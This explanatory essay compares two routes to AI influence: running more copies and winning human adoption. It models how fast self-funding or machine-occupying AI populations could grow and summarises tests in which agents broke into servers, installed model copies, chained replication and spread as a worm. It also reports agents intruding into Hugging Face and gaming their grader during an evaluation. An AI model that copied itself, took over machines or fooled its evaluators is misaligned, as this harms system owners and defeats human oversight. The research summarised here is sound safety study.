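# How AI influence could spread: running more copies or winning human adoption

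## Two ways an AI system's influence can grow

An AI system's influence can grow when more copies of it run or when more people use it and act on what it tells them. Two cases from 2026 show that these can be largely independent. In September OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, set about 10,000 copies of an unreleased model to work on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous open question about the equations of fluid motion. According to OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), the copies ran for about 88 hours, sent 2.7 million messages, wrote some 130 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) and arrived at a proof. No member of the public consulted them. ChatGPT is a single service, and by December it had more than 100 million paying subscribers and about 1.2 billion weekly users, according to Faisal's *ChatGPT Passes 100 Million Paying Subscribers as OpenAI Rolls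 Out Dots Worldwide* (2026). There is no obvious way to convert a number of copies into an equivalent number of customers.

### Copying the file and running it

A trained model is stored as a file of weights, the numbers adjusted during training. Anyone with the file and suitable hardware can run the model. Each running process is called an instance, or copy, and many instances can run from the same weights at once without repeating the training. Some developers publish their models' weights for anyone to download, and these models are called open-weight. OpenAI does not publish the weights of its strongest models.

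Copying the model file costs almost nothing. A large open-weight model is on the order of a terabyte, which crosses a ten-gigabit network link in about a quarter of an hour. Running the model costs more because, for every token it produces, the chips have to do arithmetic with billions of weights, which stay in fast, expensive memory the whole time. The computing power used for this is called inference compute, as distinct from the compute used for training. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), an analysis of ways AI could bring down civilisation, likewise states that an operator can reuse a trained model without training it again, but that each deployment still needs computation, memory, energy and maintenance.

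OpenAI's September run gives a rough idea of the price. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) reported that company executives put the cost in the "millions of dollars". That is some hundreds of dollars for each of the 10,000 copies, which ran for less than four days and wrote about 13 million tokens each on average. This is cheap compared with a mathematician, but somebody has to keep paying for as long as the copies run.

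Serving human users also takes a great deal of inference compute. Earlier in 2026, OpenAI said that its programming interfaces, through which other companies' software calls its models, were processing more than 15 billion tokens a minute. At that rate, the whole Navier–Stokes output equals less than nine minutes of business traffic, though the comparison is loose because the traffic figure presumably counts input as well as output. A service with many users therefore also has many running copies, and the cost of each copy affects how many people the service can reach. Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse* that OpenAI opened its compute-heavy assistants, called Dots, to a cheaper subscription tier and cited improved efficiency as the reason.

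### Where more copies come from

At present, copies multiply mainly because a developer starts them, either to meet demand or for a project like the one in September. In *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (2026), MIT researchers Lo and Zhao argue that even this copying, which people decide on and companies pay for, amounts to replication in the evolutionary sense. Families of models compete for computing resources, capital and attention, and those whose behaviour brings in more of these become more common. This can happen without any model wanting to reproduce.

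An agent (an AI system that carries out tasks with tools, rather than only answering) might also earn money online, rent machines with it and start more instances of itself on them. This would be self-copying, in which a system starts more instances of itself without a person deciding on each one. How fast the population grew would depend on how much each instance earns compared with what its machine costs.

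The system could instead occupy machines it has no right to use, leaving somebody else to pay. Crawley and Tanaka (2026), in *Ecology of AI Agents*, a mathematical study of how populations of AI agents might grow, cite the precedent of cryptojacking, in which criminals use other people's computers to mine cryptocurrency. The definition of self-replication in *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026), a technical report on AI risks, covers both rented and occupied machines. It requires a complete working replica (weights, application code and the software environment to run them) on other machines, without human supervision.

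Crawley and Tanaka are stricter about what counts as growth. They count an addition to the population only when it results in another active system that can itself help to add more, so copying the weights or obtaining a machine is not enough. They subtract losses, which occur when instances run out of budget or lose access, or when defenders detect them or shut them down. They are more liberal in one respect, because an addition need not be a copy. A population can also grow by starting a different, freely downloadable model or by recruiting an AI system that is already running. This is a sensible way to count for somebody watching for runaway growth. It is less helpful for judging whether one particular system's influence has grown, because a system that fills a server with a different model spreads its own tendencies only as far as the instructions it gives that model carry them.

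### Forms of adoption

Adoption means that people or institutions take up an AI system and act on its output or actions. Individual use is the simplest form, and the weekly user figures measure it. With institutional use, one purchasing decision can cover thousands of employees who didn't choose the system themselves. OpenAI claimed in July 2026, according to CTV News, that its models reach more than two million businesses. The company also says that business customers bring in over 40% of its revenue.

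Delegated authority goes further, because people give the system power to act or decide, for instance by giving it access to their accounts. OpenAI's *Introducing dots*, from September 2026, presents Dots as always-on agents, with settings for what they may access and a procedure for approving their actions. In one example from OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*, from December, the assistant notices that a television the user bought a few weeks ago now sells for $300 less, checks the shop's price-match policy, and starts a refund request once the user approves. The approval step leaves the decision with the user. A user who tells the assistant to claim all such refunds without asking has delegated a little authority, and most delegation will probably be about as undramatic. According to the December announcement, Dots are on by default in ChatGPT's enterprise plan, so organisations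 on that plan have to turn them off if they don't want them.

People can also become advocates, who promote an AI system or defend its continued running. Lo and Zhao include something similar in their model, which they call reciprocation. Instances that share weights and infrastructure can all fail together, and people then choose which systems to restore, or give extra resources to the ones whose behaviour they favour. In the model, this support can make it evolutionarily worthwhile for a system to spend some of its resources on helping people. The result depends on people being able to tell which systems helped them. If they judge badly, a system that served only its own replication also receives support. In either case, when supporters get a system more servers, its adoption by people leads to more copies of it.

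### What influence is, and why counting misses it

One can compare a new copy of an AI system with a new user by how much each adds to the system's influence, meaning the effect that its own dispositions have on what happens in the world. A disposition is a steady tendency in how the model behaves, such as a habit of flattering people or of continuing a task after being told to stop. The system's influence is how much would turn out differently if it were replaced by another that was just as capable but had different tendencies, and everything else stayed the same.

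By this test the 10,000 copies had very little influence. OpenAI picked the problem, wrote the prompts, divided the agents into groups and passed the most useful ideas between them. The effect on mathematics was large, but hardly any of it came from the system's dispositions, because an equally able model with a different character would presumably have found some proof of the same theorem. Lo and Zhao describe a capability evaluation at OpenAI, also in 2026, in which about 700 of roughly 1,200 agents took part in an unauthorised intrusion into the production systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Much of the agents' activity went into understanding or fooling the system that graded them. An equally skilled model without that preoccupation would, as far as one can tell, have left Hugging Face alone. By the same test, this run had far more influence, with about an eighth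 as many copies.

Another weakness of counting copies is that nobody agrees on how to do it. Crawley and Tanaka treat a controlling program and its internal subagents as one unit when they act as one system, so a tightly coordinated group of thousands might count as one. Shiller (2026), in *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds*, a report for the research organisation Rethink Priorities, considers one model on one cluster of chips that might hold conversations as a hundred different virtual friends. He counts a hundred, since that is how many the users meet. He also separates the number of individuals from the amount of cognitive work they do and from their significance for society, since these can differ widely. However they are counted, ten thousand copies with no accounts, money or readers would achieve little. According to *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, useful work may also depend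 on local information, specialised tools and permissions.

Counting users fails for a different reason, which is that a system's dispositions barely affect much everyday use. Someone who asks for a spreadsheet formula would get much the same one from any competent model. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for conversations where dispositions could matter more. They used an automated, privacy-preserving analysis to rate 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude, Anthropic's assistant, for their potential to distort the user's beliefs, value judgments or actions. In their example, a person is deciding whether to support a building project that would clear a forest. An assistant could lead this person to think the forest is scrubland, press the view that economic needs come first, or draft a public comment that doesn't reflect what the person thinks.

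Sharma and colleagues found severe potential of this kind in fewer than one in a thousand conversations. It was more common when people asked about relationships and lifestyle. At a rate just under one in a thousand, a service with a billion conversations a week would have nearly a million such conversations weekly. I would not read the rate as an estimate of influence, and Sharma and colleagues do not present it as one.

 

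The study covers the potential for influence rather than outcomes, and its data come from one company's users. It also leaves out benign influence, such as when a model talks someone out of a false belief. It does establish that the potential for influence varies enormously between conversations, which a user count does not capture.

A user count also doesn't show that all those people are consulting the same weights. If a hundred million people each asked a different friend for advice, the friends' quirks would mostly cancel out. One model's quirks don't cancel out, because every user gets the same ones, so a bias too slight to notice in any single conversation can still shift the overall result.

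Ordinary commercial growth therefore counts only in part. When ChatGPT gains a subscriber, OpenAI gains revenue and the subscriber gains a tool, but the system's own influence grows only to the extent that its tendencies, rather than the subscriber's wishes or the company's instructions, determine what happens next. The system's influence can be hard to separate from the company's, because a company can deliberately train a tendency into a model, and that tendency then belongs to the system but also serves the company. Shiller warns that AI systems people talk to regularly might give their makers substantial social control. One test is whether the company can retrain or withdraw the model whenever it likes. If it can, the influence was largely the company's.

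### Children and converts

Similarly, a human group such as a religious community can grow by having children or by winning converts. In 1981 Luca Cavalli-Sforza and Marcus Feldman published mathematical models of how traits spread along such paths. The online textbook chapter *Chapter 6 Vertical and horizontal transmission* defines vertical transmission as learning from parents, horizontal transmission as learning from members of one's own generation, and oblique transmission as learning from older people other than one's parents, such as teachers.

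Whether a trait spreads can depend on whom people learn it from. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Cultural Evolution* recounts Cavalli-Sforza and Feldman's example of Italian women who began to have fewer children. If daughters had learned family size only from their mothers, the habit should have become rarer, because women with small families leave fewer daughters to learn it. It spread anyway, which Cavalli-Sforza and Feldman attribute to women also learning it from their peers and from others of their mothers' generation. Horizontal transmission (between peers) also tends to change a culture faster than vertical transmission (from parent to child), a finding the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science credits to the same two researchers.

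Copying is an extreme form of vertical transmission, since a new instance inherits the weights exactly. Adoption is closer to horizontal transmission, although the convert remains a person and takes on a reliance on the system or an opinion it produced, not its whole character. Crawley and Tanaka allow a population to draw in systems that are already running, which are roughly the machine equivalent of converts.

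Copying an AI system differs from human birth because copies need no childhood. Shulman and Bostrom (2020), in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, note that a new human takes nine months to arrive and arrives as a baby, whereas an operator can immediately replace a deleted digital mind with a full-grown copy of the latest version. They argue that, with enough hardware, population changes that would take people centuries could happen within a fraction of one lifetime. This turnover happened on a small scale in OpenAI's September run, when a further-trained version of the model became available partway through and the company moved its agents to it and continued. Among people, conversion is faster than birth because it skips about twenty years of upbringing. Copying an AI system skips those years too, and is limited only by the available machines and the money to run them.

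## How fast copies multiply when they must pay for computing

Suppose an AI agent rents a machine for c dollars a day and earns r dollars a day with it, which leaves a surplus of r − c. The agent puts a share s of this surplus towards further machines. Each new machine takes K dollars of start-up money, for a deposit and for the rent until the first income arrives. Between them, N such machines have s(r − c)N dollars a day for expansion, enough to start s(r − c)N/K more. The population therefore grows exponentially, at a daily rate of

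g = s(r − c)/K

and its doubling time is ln 2 / g, where ln 2 is about 0.69.

In an invented example, rent is $480 a day, the start-up money is $3,360 (a week's rent), and the agent reinvests everything (s = 1). If each machine earns $600 a day, it has $120 left after rent, so g is about 3.6% a day and the population doubles every 19 days. If each machine earns $500, the doubling time is 116 days. Cutting earnings by a sixth makes growth six times slower because growth depends on the difference between earnings and rent, which is much smaller than either. If earnings fall below $480, each machine loses money, and the population shrinks as its savings run out.

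Real growth would be somewhat slower. A single machine with a surplus of $120 a day needs 28 days to save $3,360, and the 19-day figure only applies once many machines pool their savings. That figure also depends on each new machine earning from its first day. If each one earns nothing for its first week, the doubling time rises to 24 days. If half the surplus goes to somebody else, such as a person who lends the agent a bank account, the doubling time rises from 19 days to 39.

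Shutdowns could matter more than any of these. A machine has to survive 28 days to pay for its own replacement. If landlords, banks or defenders shut machines down sooner than that on average, the population declines even though every machine makes a profit.

The equation counts machines, and one machine can run many copies. The $480 would pay for a day on eight H100s, a widely used Nvidia chip, at $2.50 an hour each. *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026), by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the inputs to AI, explains why sharing a machine is so cheap. The chips read the model's weights for every token, about 500 gigabytes for a model with a trillion weights in a compact format. One reading can serve a whole batch of conversations, so each extra conversation adds little to the cost until the arithmetic becomes the bottleneck. The r in the equation is therefore the combined revenue of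 all the agents on the machine. If thirty agents share it, each has to bring in only $16 a day to cover the rent.

### What a machine rents for now

In mid-October 2026, the rental price of an H100 was $2.74 an hour in an index of actual transactions, while the median advertised price was $3.53, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026). Renting eight chips cost $526 a day at the transaction price and $678 at the advertised price. The table gives the doubling times, assuming that start-up money always equals a week's rent and that the whole surplus is reinvested.

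| Daily earnings per machine | Rent $480 (illustration) | Rent $526 (transactions) | Rent $678 (advertised) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $800 | 7 days | 9 days | 27 days |
| $600 | 19 days | 35 days | shrinks |
| $500 | 116 days | shrinks | shrinks |

A rent increase of about 10% lengthens the $600 machine's doubling time from 19 days to 35. Rents have since gone up again. EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) reported that H100 prices rose in the last week of November, and put the implied rent of the newer, faster B200 at $9.52 an hour. The chip research firm SemiAnalysis lists the B200 at $3.68 in its index, so the two figures evidently measure different things.

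SemiAnalysis' *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology* shows the price of renting an H100 GPU falling from $6.62 an hour in late 2023 to about $2.80 in mid-2025, then holding steady. But the price of a one-year contract rose from $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to $2.35 by March 2026, according to SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage*. Machines available without a contract sold out, and customers who had one would not give it up. When machines are this scarce, an agent with money to spend may still be unable to run more copies.

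A one-year contract lowers the price to $2.35 per chip-hour, but it typically requires prepaying about a quarter of the total. For a machine with eight chips, that is roughly $41,000, compared with less than $4,000 for a week's rent at the October price. Even if the prepayment counts towards the rent, a population of machines that each earn $600 a day would double only about every 109 days. A fast-growing population would do better to pay more per hour for a shorter commitment.

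### Whether an agent can earn the rent

The least certain number in the equation is r, the earnings of agents that work without human direction. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* summarises a November 2026 test in which Epoch gave six models real tasks from its own work. The six included Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, the two that lead Epoch's general capability index, but none met the standard Epoch expects of an employee. Thirty agents that each fall short of that standard might still earn $526 a day between them.

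People pay a lot for AI work that they supervise. Epoch AI cites reports that Apple lets some of its software engineers use up to $300 of tokens a day, and two engineers spending that much would cover the daily rent of an eight-chip machine. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, valued at the prices customers pay, has recently doubled about every month. But in both cases an employee picks the tasks, checks the results and throws away the bad ones. An agent working on its own would have to find customers, get paid and cover the cost of its own mistakes.

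Model companies' margins give a rough idea of what an agent could make by selling model output directly. Epoch AI guesses that OpenAI serves its GPT models at a gross margin of about 50%, so customers pay twice what the computing costs. By the formula, machines that earned twice their rent would double in number in about five days, or about nine if each new machine sat idle for its first week. But a gross margin leaves out the cost of staff, marketing and training, and a self-copying system would start without OpenAI's customers or reputation. Kimi K2.6, a strong open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot, sells at close to cost. That margin is more sobering, because it is what sellers get for a product that anyone else can also offer.

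### Why earnings fall as copies multiply

The economist Robin Hanson made the general argument in *The Age of Em* (2016), which describes an economy whose workers are software emulations of human brains. Once one such worker exists, another costs only the hardware to run it. As long as a worker earns more than its hardware costs, someone has a reason to make another, and each extra worker lowers the wage a little, until it is close to the cost of running a copy. Human wages can stay far above subsistence partly because the human population can't double within a year in response to high wages.

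Shulman and Bostrom also expect digital minds to multiply very quickly, but only "until limited by other constraints". Mogensen, Saad and Butlin quote this passage. If Hanson is right, one of those constraints takes effect well before the hardware runs out, because competition among the copies eliminates the surplus that pays for their growth.

The standard way to add a ceiling to exponential growth is the logistic equation:

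dN/dt = gN(1 − N/M)

M is the saturation level, usually taken as the number of copies that the obtainable compute can run. While N is small compared with M, the bracket is close to one and growth is roughly exponential. When N reaches half of M, each copy contributes to growth at half the original rate, and when N reaches M, growth stops.

Hanson's argument leads to the same equation with a different M. If earnings per machine start at r₀ and fall by b dollars for each machine added, the growth rate is s(r₀ − bN − c)/K. This is the logistic form with M = (r₀ − c)/b, the number of machines at which earnings have fallen to the rent. For example, if earnings start at $600 a day and fall by $1 for every thousand machines added, the population stops at 120,000 machines when the rent is $480 and at 74,000 when it is $526, even if the world has more chips than that. The lower of the two ceilings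 limits the population.

There are some objections to this. Copies with a common purpose might agree not to undercut one another. That would hold prices up only as long as nobody else could supply the same work, and rival companies and their models would have no reason to join in. A better objection is that cheap work creates new demand. EconoTimes' *Paid AI Model Use Climbed 79% as Average Prices Fell in November* (2026) reported that the average price of using large models, weighted by volume, fell 39% from October to November, while paid use rose 79% and total spending rose 8%. The market as a whole took in slightly more money. But a seller whose volume stayed the same lost over a third of its income in a month when GPU rents went up. (Some of the fall may come from customers moving to cheaper models, so the squeeze on any one model was probably milder.)

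Raising the ceiling adds little to the time it takes to get near it. Growing from one machine to about a million takes 20 doublings, or roughly 13 months at 19 days each. Growing to ten million takes only another 64 days. Someone forecasting the growth of a self-funding population would therefore learn more from its profit margin than from the number of chips in the world.

### How many copies the world's chips could run

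In January 2026 the world's AI chips together had the computing capacity of more than 15 million H100s, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer*. If a population rented every AI chip, M would be about 1.9 million eight-chip machines.

The number of copies is much larger and much less certain. Epoch's analysis of the compute crunch estimated how many tokens a second about 3.4 million of Nvidia's Blackwell chips could produce if they all ran Kimi K2.6. Those chips made up roughly 40% of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025. Epoch checked its first, theoretical estimate against 111 real test runs and found it was too high, because the chips reached only about 65% of their advertised arithmetic speed and 30% of their advertised memory speed.

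The corrected answer depends heavily on how much text the model has to handle at once. Epoch takes 35 tokens a second as the slowest speed a user would find acceptable. With requests of 8,000 tokens, the chips could produce 20 billion tokens a second, enough for about 570 million simultaneous streams at that speed. With requests of 25,000 tokens, they could produce 6 billion a second, enough for about 170 million streams, and with 128,000 tokens, only 500 million a second, enough for about 14 million streams. Agents tend to work with long texts, such as code and records of their past actions, so the lower figures are the relevant ones for self-copying.

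A later Epoch estimate, from October 2026, is based on memory and extends further into the future. According to the summary in Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*, the memory shipped through 2027 could support 33 to 171 million frontier-model agents at once, or billions of agents on efficient open models.

Shiller projects further still, using a simpler method. He takes the world's total computing power, multiplies it by the share that goes to what he calls digital minds (AI systems with traits such as stable goals and a personality), and divides by what one mind needs. In his moderate scenario, the world's AI chips can perform 6.2 × 10²³ operations a second in 2030. His estimates of what one mind needs include the computing power used by each of two Llama models from Meta when processing 100 tokens a second, and an estimate for the human brain of 10¹⁵ operations a second. He considers shares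 from 0.001% to 10%, and says the ends of this range "aren't particularly principled".

| Share of the world's AI compute in 2030 | Model with 7 billion weights | Model with 405 billion weights | Human-brain yardstick |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.001% | 4.4 million | 76,000 | 6,200 |
| 0.1% | 440 million | 7.6 million | 620,000 |
| 10% | 44 billion | 760 million | 62 million |

The middle column corrects an apparent error. Shiller lists 8 × 10¹⁴ operations a second for the larger Llama model, but his own rule of two operations per weight per token gives a tenth of that.

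The estimates range from about six thousand to 44 billion, a factor of seven million. Uncertainty about chips explains very little of that range, since Shiller's most pessimistic and most optimistic scenarios for 2030 differ only about 14-fold. Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?* also gives estimates that depend heavily on the method, though they vary less. Using the human brain as the yardstick gives around 100,000 workers, about 500 times fewer than Epoch's preferred method.

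Shiller and Epoch seem to disagree about whether compute will be scarce. Shiller thinks it is unlikely to be a hard limit, because people will want only so many virtual friends and assistants, and there will probably be enough chips to run them. Epoch finds that demand for tokens has been growing about tenfold a year while the capacity to produce them grows 3.4-fold, and expects prices for the largest models to rise. Both could be right, since Shiller is looking decades ahead and Epoch at the next year or two. The market Epoch describes is the one that matters for copies that pay for their own computing, because they can be outbid by anyone with a more profitable use for the chips, even if the world doesn't run out of them.

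Shiller's forecasts of demand include "free agents", systems that pursue their own goals without an assigned role. He expects relatively few of them because nobody has much reason to build them. But he notes that without regulation some might reproduce, possibly in very large numbers, and that his model of consumer demand leaves this out.

The world's capacity to run AI is growing 3.4-fold a year, doubling about every seven months. Epoch AI reports that capacity for running agents in particular grew 4.6-fold in the year to November 2026, while raw computing power grew 2.6-fold. A population that had filled its share of the world's chips could keep growing only as fast as capacity did, unless it took a larger share or its copies needed less computing power.

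### What falling prices change

Copies have been getting cheaper quickly. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, published by Epoch AI in September 2026, estimated that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year. In January 2025, scoring 75% on a test of PhD-level science cost about 30 cents a question. Less than eighteen months later, it cost 0.04 cents. The rate varies widely between tasks. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites earlier estimates of 24.5-fold a year on one set of mathematics problems and 3.23-fold on a harder set.

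Cheaper inference makes room for a larger population of copies but doesn't necessarily make it grow faster. If the work that now takes a $526 machine took a $40 share of one next year and still paid $600, the population would double in less than a day. But everyone else who sells that work would have the same lower costs, so the pay would fall. If earnings (r), rent (c) and start-up money (K) all fell 13-fold together, the growth rate g = s(r − c)/K would stay the same. M would rise, because the same chips could run 13 times as many copies of equal ability.

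Falling prices may even hurt a system that copies itself, because much of the fall comes from newer models that do the same work with less computing. Chips alone improve much more slowly, with performance per dollar rising about 30% a year by the Epoch figures that Shiller uses. A population that keeps its original weights benefits only from the better chips.

Suppose the price of the copies' work falls 13-fold a year while their rent stays the same. Machines that initially earn 25% more than their rent will only break even after 32 days, by which time the population has grown by about 70%. Machines that initially earn double their rent reach that point after 99 days, and by the simple formula their population multiplies about 500-fold before it stops growing. These cases are pessimistic for the copies, because prices for finished work probably fall more slowly than prices for tokens, since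 buyers take time to switch and people still do much of the work. They suggest that a self-funding population might stay small if it starts with a small margin, but could become large before prices fell too far if it starts with a large one.

The population could keep up by moving to a newer open-weight model. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that the best of these have trailed the best closed models by only about four months since January 2026. But the population would lose most of the original system's dispositions in the move. The same short lag limits how long customers will pay extra for a closed model that is better than anything they could download.

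### Whose machines the copies run on

Copies on the developer's own machines pay no rent, but they use chips the company could otherwise use to serve customers or train its next model. The developer also has far more computing power than a self-funding population could soon rent. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI. At the October rent, that would pay for about 200,000 eight-chip machines. A population that started with one machine and doubled every 35 days would need about two years to catch up if Anthropic's spending kept quadrupling every year. AI 2027's 2025 *Compute Forecast* projected that by late 2027 a leading company could run about a million fast copies on 6% of its compute.

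Large numbers of copies are therefore most likely to appear first where a company wants them, and how much the company decides to spend will limit their growth. Unauthorised copies would have to run on computing capacity that nobody was using or watching closely.

Anyone who can pay and pass the provider's identity checks can rent machines. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* finds that much of the world's AI compute is outside the leading labs. At the end of 2025, five companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) held about 71% of the world's AI compute, according to Epoch AI. Some of them rent out much of what they own, but they choose their customers.

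Competition for computing power would limit how fast a self-funding AI population could grow. A system able to do any remote job could use the earnings from each machine to rent another. But its developer and the developer's competitors could do the same, with better credit and a head start, and their bids would raise rents until the least profitable users dropped out. Governments might also reserve chips for national security. A self-funding population would do best while it was too small to affect rents and its work was still hard to get elsewhere.

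On occupied machines the owner pays for the computing, so c is close to zero. The growth rate is then roughly the number of machines each copy takes over per day, minus the share of machines the population loses per day. If each copy took over one machine a month and owners or defenders cleared out a tenth of the occupied machines each week, the population would still grow, but it would shrink if they cleared out a third each week. The next section covers what tests have measured about the rate of takeover.

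Memory limits which machines are worth using. A trillion-weight model needs about 500 gigabytes just for its weights, and hardware with that much memory is expensive and mostly sits in professionally run data centres. Shiller points out that AI models can also run on other hardware, which his totals leave out. In the same compact format, a model with 7 billion weights takes up about 3.5 gigabytes, which fits on an ordinary laptop. Laptops are plentiful, but a copy that small could sell customers little that they couldn't get by downloading a similar model themselves.

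## What tests show about AI systems copying themselves

How fast copies could spread across occupied machines depends on how often each copy gets onto another machine and starts working there. The available measurements come from laboratory tests in which researchers tell a model to copy itself and count how often it succeeds.

Such tests measure capability, which is whether a system can copy itself. Propensity, which is whether it tries to copy itself without being told to, is harder to test because researchers have to create a situation in which copying would be useful without suggesting it. Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026) draw this distinction in *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, a study for Palisade Research, which tests AI systems for dangerous abilities. To spread on its own initiative, a system needs both capability and propensity, but capability is enough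 if a person wants it to spread.

### Tests that supplied the machine

Researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai ran the first widely noticed tests in 2024. In a larger round in March 2025, they tested 32 AI systems, and 11 set up working copies of themselves. The researchers had given the systems access to the machine where the copy would run. One system, which used Alibaba's open-weight model Qwen2.5-32B, succeeded in 70% of attempts, according to Air and colleagues. So by early 2025, anyone could download a model that could copy itself onto a machine it already had access to.

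In 2025, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, published RepliBench (Black, Cooper Stickland and colleagues), a set of 86 tasks in 20 families. The tasks cover obtaining resources, getting model weights out of where they are stored, setting up copies on new machines, and keeping those copies running for long periods. Black and colleagues tested five leading models and concluded that none was yet a credible threat, although the models could do many of the components and were improving rapidly. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a success rate above 50% on 15 of the 20 families. Models failed the identity checks required of new customers renting a machine.

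The 50% figure is easy to overinterpret because it allowed ten attempts per task. A model that succeeds on only 7% of single attempts will succeed at least once in ten about half the time. Those odds are good for an agent that can keep trying unnoticed, but worse if a failed attempt gets its account blocked. Air and colleagues also note that RepliBench scored the components separately and never in one continuous run. This matters because errors accumulate. A process with ten steps, each of which works 90% of the time, completes all ten only 35% of the time.

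The AI Security Institute reported that the success rate in its self-replication evaluations rose from 5% in 2023 to 60% in 2025. The main tests of 2026 didn't measure whether models can now pass an identity check, because the agents broke into machines instead of renting them.

### Breaking in and copying in one run

In May 2026, Air and colleagues tested breaking in and copying as a single task. They gave an agent one instruction, to break into a particular server and install a complete working copy of a model there, and did not intervene after that. A run counted as a success if the copy answered requests. The table gives the results for a single server.

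| Model | Release | Runs | Refusals | Working copies | Success rate without refusals | Success rate in all runs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | 36 | 0 | 2 | 6% | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 43 | 6 | 6 | 16% | 14% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 40 | 4 | 29 | 81% | 73% |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 50 | 3 | 0 | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.1 | November 2025 | 127 | 42 | 0 | 0% | 0% |
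| GPT-5.4 | March 2026 | 82 | 46 | 12 | 33% | 15% |
| Qwen3.5-122B | open-weight | 124 | 77 | 9 | 19% | 7% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | open-weight | 26 | 1 | 0 | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen3.6-35B | open-weight | 31 | 0 | 4 | 13% | 13% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | open-weight | 59 | 11 | 16 | 33% | 27% |

The rate rose from 6% for Opus 4 to 81% for Opus 4.6, which came out nine months later. The individual figures are rough because there were so few runs. The true rate could plausibly be between 65% and 90% for Opus 4.6 and between 20% and 50% for GPT-5.4, so the tie between GPT-5.4 and the much smaller Qwen3.6-27B may be partly luck. The rise from one generation to the next is too large to be explained by luck. All of these models are now several releases old.

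Air and colleagues leave refusals out of their headline rates, which is reasonable for measuring capability, since somebody who wanted to use a model this way would reword the request until it worked. Including refusals cuts the rate for GPT-5.4 by more than half. It barely changes the rate for Opus 4.6, the most capable model in the table, which refused only four times in 40.

The servers were easy targets. Each had one simple, deliberately placed weakness and was otherwise undefended, and the models were told what to do. The Claude and GPT models have no access to their own weights, so they installed Qwen3.5-122B instead of copying themselves. Only the Qwen runs tested whether a model could copy itself. The 81% therefore measures how well Opus 4.6 can spread another company's model.

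Growth also requires the copies to make further copies. Air and colleagues saved the servers that Qwen3.5-122B had taken over and used them as starting points for attacks on new ones. The success rate was 19% for the first copy, 9% for the second and 6% for the third. With a single try at each step, a chain of three would work about once in a thousand attempts. A real population of copies could try many machines at every step, so these odds would slow its growth but might not stop it.

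In a separate demonstration, the researchers started Qwen3.6-27B on a rented server in Canada and gave it instructions once. It copied itself to a server in the United States, that copy made another in Finland, and that one made a third in India. The three copies took 2 hours and 41 minutes, or about 54 minutes each. The researchers then ended the experiment, though the last copy was still able to continue. At the 33% success rate in the table, three successes in a row would happen about once in 27 tries, so this single successful run is weak evidence of typical performance.

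In *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*, Guan, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) tested a worm, a program that spreads from computer to computer without human help. It used an open-weight model small enough to run on a single GPU. They released the worm 15 times, for seven days each, on an isolated network of 33 machines that included Linux servers, Windows computers and internet-connected devices. The machines had various common weaknesses, and the worm had to find each machine's weaknesses on its own.

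On average, the worm gained control of 23.1 of the 33 machines (70%) and copied itself to 20.4 (62%). (The paper gives 73.8% for machines under the worm's control, which seems to be a share of the 31.3 weaknesses the worm identified.) The longest line of copies in a run averaged 5.1 generations. The worm also exploited three weaknesses that became public only in 2026, after the model's training data ended, so it wasn't limited to what the model had learned in training.

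Some copies were incomplete. Machines too weak to run the model ran only the surrounding software and relied on a stronger infected machine for the reasoning. Crawley and Tanaka would still count these partial copies as growth if they helped to infect other machines. Guan and colleagues left out features that would have helped the worm hide, so the experiment shows how far it could spread without concealment in a network they had made vulnerable.

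### Copying onto cheap devices

The Palisade chain ran on data-centre chips with 80 gigabytes of memory. In *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, Zhou and Freeman (2026) concluded that small models may be months away from being able to copy themselves across consumer devices such as smart ovens and off-brand television boxes. Both work on Anthropic's Frontier Red Team, which studies dangerous capabilities.

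Only part of the researchers' work used real devices of that sort. They bought 15 Android television boxes with 4 gigabytes of memory, at about $55 each, and split Google's open-weight Gemma 4, a model with 26 billion weights, across all of them. It ran at 0.39 tokens a second, according to The Dispute Index's *Anthropic's self-replicating AI warning and its critics* (2026). That is about 34,000 tokens a day and roughly 90 times slower than the minimum speed Epoch AI assumes a user would accept. The test showed that a usable model can run on such boxes, but the researchers set it up themselves, so it did not show whether a model could copy itself onto them.

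Another experiment tested whether a small model, Qwen3.5-9B (9 billion weights), could install and run a model on nine kinds of hardware. It succeeded on eight. When each generation left notes for the next, the success rate rose from 45% in the first generation to as much as 84% in later ones, Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic says small AI models could soon copy themselves onto everyday devices*. Successive copies might therefore get better at spreading without any change to their weights.

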